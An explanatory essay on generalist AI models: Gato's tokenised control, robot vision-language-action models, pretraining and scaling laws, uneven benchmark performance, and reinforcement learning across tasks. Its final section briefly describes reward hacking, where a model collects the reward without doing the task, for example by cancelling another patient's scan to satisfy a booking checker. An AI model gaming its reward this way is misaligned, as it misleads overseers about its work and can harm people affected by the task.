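In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single transformer trained on 604 tasks. Eight were text and image tasks, such as captioning photographs. The other 596 were control tasks, including Atari games, mazes, simulated robots and a real robot arm that stacked blocks. Most of the control data were recordings of specialist agents that had already learned to do one task well.

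The team split text into word fragments numbered from 0 to 31,999 and cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Button presses were already whole numbers. Joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, so the team divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

Suppose a command of 1 turns a robot's elbow 90 degrees one way and −1 turns it 90 degrees the other way. A turn of 27 degrees is then 0.3. Its bin is the whole-number part of

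(0.3 + 1) × 512 = 665.6,

so the command falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. To carry it out, the program converts the token back to the middle of its bin, 0.2998, which is a turn of 26.98 degrees. Coding a command in this way never changes it by more than about a tenth of a degree.

Some sensor readings fall outside the range from −1 to 1. The team first compressed these with the formula

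F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(100|x| + 1) / ln(25,601),

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. It turns a reading of 2 into 0.52, and it preserves finer distinctions between small readings than between large ones.

In the sequence for each moment of a task, the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action. The training loss is

L = −Σ mₗ · ln p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁),

where sₗ is the token in position l, p is the probability the model gave it, and mₗ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Because of this mask, Gato had to reproduce what the specialist did but did not have to predict the next image. It is therefore an imitator, without the explicit world model that LeCun's plan calls for.

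A simulated arm may have several possible tasks in the same scene, so Gato needed something to identify the task, like the number c in the two-task example. The team began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another recording of the same task. Half of these extracts came from the end of the recording, where the finished result was visible.

Google DeepMind (2022) describes how the trained model controls a game or a robot.

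1. The program converts a prompt, such as a demonstration, into tokens.
2. It adds the tokens of the first observation.
3. Gato produces the action one token at a time.
4. The program decodes the action and sends it to the game or robot, which returns a new observation. The program adds this to the sequence and goes back to step 3.

Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters, which made it small enough to control a real robot arm without long delays. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the specialist for each task scores 100, it scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. With the real arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about half the time, roughly as often as a model built only for stacking.

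The team also kept four tasks out of training. They wanted to teach Gato these tasks through a demonstration in the prompt, but useful demonstrations were longer than the 1,024 tokens it could take in at once. Instead they fine-tuned a smaller version, training it further on examples of each new task. Its earlier training helped it learn to balance a pole, assemble a part and collect apples in a maze, but did not help with the Atari game Boxing, which looks very different from the other games.

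Larger models have since replaced Gato, and most of them start from a model already trained on images and text. One early successor, *RoboCat* (2023), focused on robot arms. It needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations to learn a new task, and could then practise on real robots and generate more data for its own training.

### Whether data from other robots helps

A common format lets engineers mix recordings from different robots, but robots differ in their joints, grippers and cameras, so training on the mixture could make a model perform worse. In 2023, 21 institutions pooled about a million recordings from 22 types of robot for the Open X-Embodiment project and trained an existing model, RT-1, on them. In five laboratories with little data, it succeeded about one and a half times as often as the laboratories' own methods. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, RT-1 did not improve, apparently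 because the model was too small, but a model with 55 billion parameters did.

Another test showed that much of the benefit came from recordings of a different robot performing similar tasks. The researchers asked Google's robot to perform skills that were missing from its own recordings but present in those of a smaller arm. A model trained without the pooled data succeeded 27 per cent of the time, and one trained with it succeeded 76 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed only the smaller arm's recordings from the pooled data, success fell to 43 per cent.

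The robotics start-up Physical Intelligence found a comparable effect in 2025 with π₀.₅, a model for household tasks. Its training data included about 400 hours from the type of mobile robot used in the tests. The full model followed 86 per cent of instructions on tasks like those in its training. A version trained without data from other types of robot followed 74 per cent, and one trained without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes followed 66 per cent.

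### How a vision-language-action model works

π₀.₅ is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, now the most common type of general model for robots. Developers take a model that can already describe images and answer questions about them, and train it further on robot recordings until it can turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π₀.₇*, describe Physical Intelligence's later model, which has about 5 billion parameters. Some 4 billion of them belong to the vision-language part, and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the movements.

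π₀.₇'s action expert starts with random numbers for the next 50 commands and refines them all together in five steps, rather than outputting tokens. With Gato's tokens, two arms with six joints each, receiving 50 commands a second, would need 600 tokens for every second of movement, even without the grippers. The vision-language part still learns from action tokens during training, but the robot doesn't have to wait for them, so Gato's single format has survived mainly as a way of training.

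If one operator folds a shirt slowly and neatly while another folds it fast and badly, a network that imitates both may produce something in between. Ai and colleagues therefore also labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and included these labels in the prompt. When the robot works, the prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes.

The researchers tested these labels by training eight models to fold laundry. They used the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings, or all of them, and trained one model with labels and one without on each set. Adding worse recordings kept improving the models with labels, but could make the models without labels worse. This matters because good demonstrations are expensive to collect, while robots produce failed attempts at no extra cost.

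π₀.₇ also bears on the claim that a broad system must lose to specialists. Without further training, it roughly matched earlier models that the company had tuned separately for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it finished more boxes and laundry per hour. However, its training data included recordings of those specialists at work. As with Gato, engineers had trained specialists first and then combined their skills in one model.

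### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Ai and colleagues tested π₀.₇ in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The model had to carry out 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill, and did much better than the company's earlier models. Across their experiments, success rates were often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks and between 60 and 80 per cent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

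In one test, π₀.₇ folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten expert operators who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them. The model grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better than the grasp in its training data.

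Longer tasks at first needed a person's help. The robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when told to, but it could when someone talked it through the steps. The researchers then used those instructions to train a second model that prompts the first, and the robot could do the whole task without a person. In an early experiment, about half an hour of rewriting the instructions raised the success rate from 5 to 95 per cent, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

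It is hard to know how new these tasks were. Ai and colleagues say their dataset is so large that related skills may appear in it under other labels, and videos of people had shown similar appliances. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining known skills. That is reasonable for air fryers, but it suggests that success on a new task will depend on how close it is to the recordings. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data reduced performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

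Researchers outside the company have reported lower scores for other models. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π₀.₅ on simulated household tasks. Among the tasks in its training, the model always succeeded at taking meat off a grill but never at placing cups. On tasks outside its training, its success rate averaged 24 per cent. It could close a microwave but failed to close a laptop.

*LM-X* (2026) compared a new model with π₀.₅ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on seven tasks with real robots. All three received extra training on each task, and the researchers deliberately chose robots that were rare or absent in their own model's earlier training. *VP-VLA* (2026) tested two older versions of GR00T on simulated tasks that involved moving objects around a table. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports results for a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of robot recordings.

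| Model | Test | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₇ | Real robots, familiar tasks | often above 90 |
| π₀.₇ | Real robots, unfamiliar tasks or robots | 60–80 |
| LM-X | Seven tasks on real robots, after training on each | 73.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | The same seven tasks | 50.7 |
| π₀.₅ | The same seven tasks | 36.4 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Simulated kitchen tasks, some in new combinations | 57.4 |
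| GR00T N1.5 | Simulated tabletop tasks | 48.2 |
| GR00T N1.6 | The same tabletop tasks | 47.6 |
| π₀.₅ | Simulated tasks outside its training | 24 |

The rows are not a ranking, because the tests differ in difficulty and researchers presenting a new model have little reason to tune its rivals well. The trials are also few. *LM-X* used 20 for each task, and a robot that succeeds in 10 of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Even so, no model in the table is nearly as reliable as a nurse on unfamiliar work. The Xiaomi model beat the previous best by 10.8 points, with its largest gain on new combinations of tasks, so more data seems to help.

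Google DeepMind has extended its models from robot arms to whole bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes control "from feet to fingertips" and robots that work as a team. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can walk a humanoid robot across a room and tidy up, though its dexterity still lags. DeepMind followed it in November with a version that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

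### Agents for games and virtual worlds

Progress is easier in games, where a program can record every action exactly and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) trained one model to play video games, operate user interfaces, navigate and control simulated robots. Imitation alone produced a capable agent that rarely recovered from its own mistakes, because recordings of experts contain few mistakes. The finished agent picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated scenes 83 per cent of the time. It beat an agent trained by trial and reward that had direct access to the simulator's data on where everything was.

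SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional games from the image on the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini, DeepMind's general language model, and can discuss its goals with the player. Because most computer games accept the same keys and mouse movements, such an agent can try a new game without changing its interface. Robots have no equivalent set of shared controls, since a command that lifts a cup with one robot's arm may knock it over with another's.

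Following written directions through unfamiliar buildings is closer to physical work. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) used one model for navigation and for controlling several types of robot arm. In two sets of simulated buildings that were not in its training data, the model reached the destination 57.5 and 59.6 per cent of the time. Despite its wider range of tasks, it scored 0.6 points higher on the first set than StreamVLN, a model designed for navigation.

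### Why physical work lags behind

Newman writes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that nearly all of AI's visible progress is in work that a person can do inside a computer. Newman adds that robot videos are poor evidence, since a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Sales figures aren't conclusive evidence of progress either. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, but many are research or showpiece machines.

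The most obvious reason is the shortage of data. People have written an enormous amount of text for their own purposes, and it contains the words a model has to learn to produce. A video of a nurse inserting a cannula does not record the force her fingers apply or the angles of her joints. Someone usually has to operate a robot by hand to record these, and each hour of recording takes at least an hour of work.

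Physical contact makes the problem harder because small errors can matter more. A needle that is two millimetres off can miss the vein, whereas a small error in a sentence may leave its meaning intact. π₀.₇ receives camera images and joint positions but no touch readings, and its robots have simple two-fingered grippers. A nurse feels for a vein before looking for it, and encoding the model's inputs as tokens cannot supply that missing touch information.

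Robots also have to act in real time. A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, which is too little time for a model of 5 billion parameters to compute each one separately. π₀.₇ therefore plans one second of movement at a time, and the robot carries out the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while the model prepares the next plan. Ai and colleagues trained it to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

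Robots' failures are also harder to undo. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again, but a robot that fails may have broken a cup or hurt somebody. Testing for rare failures takes a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails no more than once in a thousand attempts, engineers need about 3,000 successes in a row. At five minutes per attempt, that is 250 hours of testing for one task, and they would have to repeat much of it after any significant change to the model.

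Finally, a skill learned on one body may not suit another. The shirt-folding result is good evidence that models can sometimes transfer skills between bodies, but it involved two pairs of arms with similar grippers. It is weaker evidence for such transfer from a gripper to a five-fingered hand.

### The case for simulation, video and world models

Optimists think developers can get around the shortage of robot recordings. People have filmed themselves doing almost every kind of manual work, and a simulator can run thousands of attempts in parallel without damaging a robot. Developers already train many walking controllers in simulation and then use them on real robots.

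There is now some evidence for video as well. According to its list of research, Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that the ability to learn robot tasks from videos of people emerges as its models grow. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person human video, or roughly 170 years of waking experience, and claims to have found a scaling law, meaning a predictable improvement with more data. The claim comes from a press release by the company that sells the robots, but the amount of video is about ten times that of the robot data used to train Xiaomi's model.

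The best evidence for learned world models comes from π₀.₇. Before the robot moves, a separate model with 14 billion parameters, first trained on images from the web, can generate images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. With these images, the industrial arms folded shirts more successfully. A robot also needed them to move food from a microwave to a fridge, a task its training data showed only in reverse. The images made little difference on short new tasks, such as wiping headphones.

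Pictures can show a model what a finished task looks like, but they are less useful for teaching it how hard to press. Simulators have a related weakness, because rigid blocks are much easier to model accurately than skin, cloth or a vein that rolls away from a needle. Zholus and colleagues' large world model still failed at most of its pick-and-place attempts.

Researchers disagree about whether more data will be enough. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics calls the premise that it will be fundamentally flawed (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*). LeCun argues that the methods that worked for language do not work for robotics. The article describes today's best robots as highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. That is too strong as a general statement, given π₀.₇'s results on unfamiliar tasks, but a robot that fails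 20 to 40 per cent of the time would still be unsuitable for most jobs.

### What a common format supplies

When Gato appeared, a reader on the forum LessWrong commented under *A Generalist Agent* that anyone who could build specialised agents for thousands of tasks could now easily combine them: "Just tokenize data from all the tasks". This has held up well as a description of the interface. One model can take in text, images and the state of a robot, and output words, key presses or movements. The first of the six requirements, a common interface, is largely met, except for touch and other senses that the recordings leave out.

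But the reader's conclusion depends on having specialised agents for thousands of tasks, and the format does not help produce them. It can represent any movement of a robot's arm, including those needed to insert a cannula, but the model still has to learn which sequence of movements is right from recordings of that task or similar ones. Later models can learn from considerably less similar tasks than Gato could, and coaching in plain language sometimes replaces new recordings altogether.

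Putting one model to commercial use still takes separate work for each task. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its models to other companies. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an autonomous loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab, and a robot that learned, after four days of work by its makers, to smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Each task had its own problems, such as an inside-out garment or an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop, but the companies improved their robots in much the same way. They collected demonstrations, trained the model, tested it, and used the failures to decide what to collect next.

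Each company still goes through that cycle for its own task. A shared model shortens the cycle, and four days is very little compared with the time it takes to build a robot's control system from scratch. Physical Intelligence itself says that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require an entire company. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that investors were discussing valuing the company at about $20 billion that month, so they evidently expect the remaining work to shrink.

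## Pretraining on broad data

Pretraining is the broad first stage of training a language model. Developers gather trillions of tokens of text, most of which people wrote for their own purposes, and train one model to predict each token from the ones before it. This stage doesn't require the list of tasks that multitask learning starts with, or the recordings of tasks that robot models start with. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from a Stanford workshop, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks.

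### How next-token prediction teaches unlisted tasks

Suppose a nursing textbook contains the sentence "A patient who weighs 70 kg and needs 5 mg per kg should receive 350 mg." When training reaches "350", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "350" a probability of 0.01, its loss on that token is 4.6, and if it gives 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Predicting that a number comes next lowers the loss a little, and predicting a number in the usual range of doses lowers it more. But textbooks contain many such sentences with different numbers, and only multiplication brings the loss close to zero on all of them. Gradient descent therefore tends to shift the parameters towards values that let the model multiply, although nobody labelled the sentence as arithmetic.

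Other skills help predict other passages. Translation helps when an English leaflet is followed by its Spanish version, and diagnosis helps when a case report ends with the diagnosis. Each token after the first is the right answer to one training example, so a page of 1,000 tokens supplies 999 examples without any labelling. In effect, pretraining is multitask learning in which the weight of each task depends on how much people have written about it.

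### Tasks specified only in the prompt

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which isn't always what a user wants. If the prompt is a question about the dose of a drug, the most likely continuation may be another exam question rather than an answer. Developers used to solve this by fine-tuning the model on examples of a single task. They now also fine-tune it on many kinds of instructions, each paired with a good response, so that it learns to follow instructions in general. They usually then train it further with reinforcement learning.

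In-context learning requires no change to the parameters at all. Suppose a ward has just invented a code for its incident reports, and a nurse types these lines:

- Bed 4, chest pain, 02:10 → C4-0210
- Bed 11, fall, 14:35 → F11-1435
- Bed 7, headache, 09:20 →

A capable model continues with H7-0920 because the two finished lines specify the task. Nobody trained it to write this code, which didn't exist until that morning.

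*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, could perform tasks without fine-tuning. At the time, a good result on a language task usually required fine-tuning on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of examples of that task. GPT-3 received at most about a hundred, all in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, it answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several. The last score beat those of models fine-tuned for the quiz under the same rules. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, including one on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

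*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model infers which hidden concept the examples share. After the first line of the ward's code, C could stand for "chest" or "cardiac". The F in the second line fits "fall" but not a category such as "trauma", so the first-letter rule becomes more probable. Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on artificial documents. In-context learning appeared in both, although the training did not explicitly target it.

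It is harder to say whether the model has learned anything new. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the prompt or recognised patterns it had seen in training. The ward's code is new, but the model produces it by copying a letter, a bed number and a time into a fixed pattern, which is not a new skill. The model also loses whatever it picks up once the prompt is gone, so in-context learning is not a substitute for lasting learning.

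### One objective in place of thousands of datasets

Pretraining was still the largest step so far towards a unified method. Kaiser and colleagues' network and Gato both needed more training data for each new task. Users can give a pretrained language model a new task in a sentence, and because it is trained with a single loss, developers don't have to collect thousands of separate labelled datasets. Brown and colleagues mention critiquing a short story as a task for which such a dataset is hard to collect, but people had already produced much of the necessary data by publishing reviews.

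Pretraining on broad data does much to meet two of the six requirements, a training signal for every task and transfer to unlisted tasks. However, the loss measures only how well the model predicts what the writer wrote, so a discharge letter that baffled the patient counts as much as a clear one. A model can learn what nurses typically write to frightened patients without any evidence of which words calmed them.

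### The scaling law

Developers can predict how much the loss will fall as they add parameters and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
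- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the penalty for having a limited amount of training data.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published constants fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed the data from a graph and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these values to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

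| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same computation to train. Gopher had too little data for its size, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters. For a fixed amount of training computation, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train some models far beyond this ratio because smaller models are cheaper to run.

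The imaginary model would need a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla, since computation is roughly proportional to N × D, but its loss would be only 0.09 lower. This would raise the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9 to 15.2 per cent, while a perfect model would reach 16.2. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the models used in the fit, and other formulas exist. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) adds that with enough computation, E makes up almost the whole loss, and the law no longer helps developers choose between ways of training.

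### Why average loss does not predict dependable tasks

A model can get much better or worse at one skill while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in ten million is the answer to a dose calculation, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1. The typical probability of the right answer has risen from 5 to 90 per cent, but the average loss has fallen by only 0.0000003.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that performance on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Details of the test also affected the trend. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same collection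 of text.

These patterns are partly predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learned from the records of other models' training and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. But the network needs earlier scores on a task to make a forecast, so someone has to choose which tasks to test, even though pretraining itself doesn't require a list of tasks.

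### How often a concept appears in the data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked whether the concepts that models seem to handle without training examples had appeared in their training data. They tested 34 models that match or generate images and counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data. Performance on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in its training examples. If that amount were 10 percentage points, going from 40 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as many examples. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. Most concepts are rare in the training data, so the models had learned many of them badly.

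*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) later found that accuracy also depended on how strongly two concepts were associated in the training data, so a familiar object in an unusual combination could cause errors. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reported that the language model GPT-5 had factual accuracy scores of 0.74 to 0.88 when writing about well-known subjects, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found a milder problem in GPT-5.4, which produced fewer of the known facts about obscure subjects, though the share of its statements that were correct hardly changed.

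The best models can now recall at least something about most rare facts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions about thinly documented facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed to give a documented answer, or added a wrong one, less than 3 per cent of the time, but they gave both documented answers to only about half the questions. In one family of models, the failure rate fell from 81 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 8.5 per cent with 397 billion. Models were also more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one.

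Researchers disagree about whether models need to see a name to recall this knowledge. When *ShadowBench* (2026) replaced the names of niche entertainment subjects with indirect descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell 17 points and GPT-5.4's fell 21. Pan and colleagues made a similar change and found no significant difference across eight leading models. Their clues may have been easier, since one described a nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the Nobel Peace Prize, which clearly identifies Mother Teresa.

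Looking facts up can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but it can also make its answers worse. On *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, GPT-5.5 scored 76.3 per cent, while most models scored below 40. Web search lowered GPT-5.5's score by 11.8 points, often because the model settled on an incorrect answer from the correct category.

### Uneven performance on similar tasks

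A model may do one task well and fail at another that looks almost the same. Researchers call this jagged performance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that appeared similar.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the best recent measurement. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. At least three of four people had solved the original question in each group. The researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The table gives the results as percentages.

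| Model | One attempt at one question | All 16 attempts at a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |

Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, but the comparison favours them because they were not asked each question 16 times and Kelly and colleagues had picked questions that earlier models got wrong. The models are hard to rely on because of the pattern of their errors. Astra was almost as likely to answer a question correctly in all four attempts as in a single attempt, so most of its errors came from particular questions that it got wrong nearly every time. In one group of four versions of a spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same version, yet all 18 together made only 11 errors in 324 attempts at the other three. A hospital that tested a model on one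 of those three would have had no warning that it might fail the fourth.

Some of this unevenness comes from the training objective. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models trained to predict text would do better when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the effect in OpenAI's o1, which decoded a simple cipher correctly 92 per cent of the time when the message was probable and 47 per cent when it was improbable. Traces of the effect remain in the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, in 8 per cent of which the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise.

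The best models have nearly overcome the older weakness with symbols, though. Astra got all 16 attempts right 98.3 per cent of the time on groups of questions about arithmetic, sorting and manipulating strings of characters. About three-quarters of the remaining errors across all the models were in visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less. For Gemini 4 Carbon, longer reasoning raised the score from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision. Nurses rely on visual perception to read a crowded monitor or count tablets in a tray.

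Models that depend on training data can still produce answers that nobody has written before. Kelly and colleagues mention computer-checked progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Such results also rely on training by reward, so they don't show what pretraining could do alone.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Training on more text about the same subjects will not supply knowledge that people never write down. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) argues that most of what makes an organisation effective is tacit, such as how its best negotiators close a deal. The paper promotes a system for capturing this knowledge, so its claim may be exaggerated, but management researchers have made the same point since the 1990s. An experienced nurse, for example, may know that one patient says "fine" when he is in pain, and that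 a certain doctor never answers the first call.

Other knowledge is written down but private, such as patients' notes and the ward's procedures. Pretraining usually misses this too, but the gap is much easier to fix, because a hospital can put its procedures in the prompt.

Tacit knowledge may also be easier to recover than it seems. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer experts' unspoken rules from records of their behaviour and express them in words that help novices. This could work well for deciding which patient to see first, if the hospital logs those decisions. It is much less promising for finding a vein by touch, because ordinary medical records don't describe what the nurse felt.

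### Unification around transformers

Almost all the models in these tests are transformers, and some researchers have criticised the spread of this one design across the field. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, reject the idea that success across many tasks shows that neural networks share a basis with human intelligence. They cite six minimum conditions for a biologically inspired network, proposed in 1998. Artificial networks met two of them then and have made little progress on the rest. The usual training method adjusts the whole network from one overall error, whereas learning in the brain seems to depend on signals available locally. Transformers came out of research on translation and were not based on biology, and engineers chose both the design and the training method because they worked.

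The later evidence mostly supports them. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which the models did poorly. The selection of questions may have exaggerated the contrast, but two systems with the same basis would be unlikely to differ this much. The difference matters little for automation, since a machine could do a nurse's work without resembling a nurse's brain.

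Fishman and Hancox-Li also worry that convergence leaves other methods unexplored. Software, skills and enthusiasm have built up around neural networks, so a rival method starts at a disadvantage and may look worse than it is. They point out that older image networks became competitive with transformers once researchers gave them some of the same engineering improvements. Scientists also like to confirm a result by independent methods, which is difficult if every method is a version of the same one. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) similarly criticises locking in a single recipe.

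Since 2022, transformers have controlled robots, written software and helped prove theorems, so concentrating on them has worked well. That does not refute the argument about neglected methods, because nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. The spatial puzzle that 15 models from three companies failed shows the kind of shared weakness that the critics feared. On the other hand, Pan and colleagues calculated that choosing the best answer from their 32 models would raise the share of complete answers from 52 to 81 per cent, so models with similar designs can evidently still differ in the knowledge they contain.

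The next-token objective also does not depend on the transformer. Xie and colleagues' LSTMs learned in context too, and some developers already combine the transformer with other designs. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, combines transformer layers with Mamba, another way of processing sequences. It ranked third for complete answers among the ten largest open models that Pan and colleagues tested.

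## Reinforcement learning across many tasks

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict what people wrote, whether or not their words had the effect they wanted. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Since 2024 the leading companies have relied on this method to improve their models' reasoning and to turn the models into agents, which work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet.

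### How a model learns from scored attempts

Suppose a company wants to train a model to manage appointments in a hospital's booking system. It builds a copy of the system with invented patients and writes the instruction "Move Mrs Shah's scan to the first free slot after Tuesday."

1. A program resets the copy and gives the model the instruction.
2. The model writes tokens, some of which are commands to find a patient or change a booking, and reads what the system returns.
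3. When the model stops, a checker looks up the booking and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program repeats these steps until it has, say, eight attempts. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed.
5. The program works out how each attempt compares with the rest of the group and updates the parameters.

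For step 5, many developers use group relative policy optimisation, which Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, set out for agents. Each attempt i gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation),

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Leaving out some safeguards against large changes, the update is

θ ← θ + η Σ Aᵢ ∇ ln p(attempt i),

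where p is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then gets a normalised reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
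|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed.

### What each new task needs

The booking task needed an environment where the model could act, a checker that is hard to fool, and a model that already succeeded sometimes, each of which takes work to produce.

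In early 2026, Barber and Denain collected accounts for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and whatever determines their effects, such as files or a simulated website. A task adds an instruction and a checker. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one. Quality varies a lot, and a researcher at one laboratory complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

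The people they interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. A model asked to repair some software might find the finished repair in a later version of the code, left in by mistake. In the hospital example, a checker that only confirmed Mrs Shah's new appointment would also reward a model that had cancelled another patient's scan to make room. Even ordinary software tests are unreliable checkers. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that a faulty program can pass a short series of tests and a correct one can fail because of its formatting.

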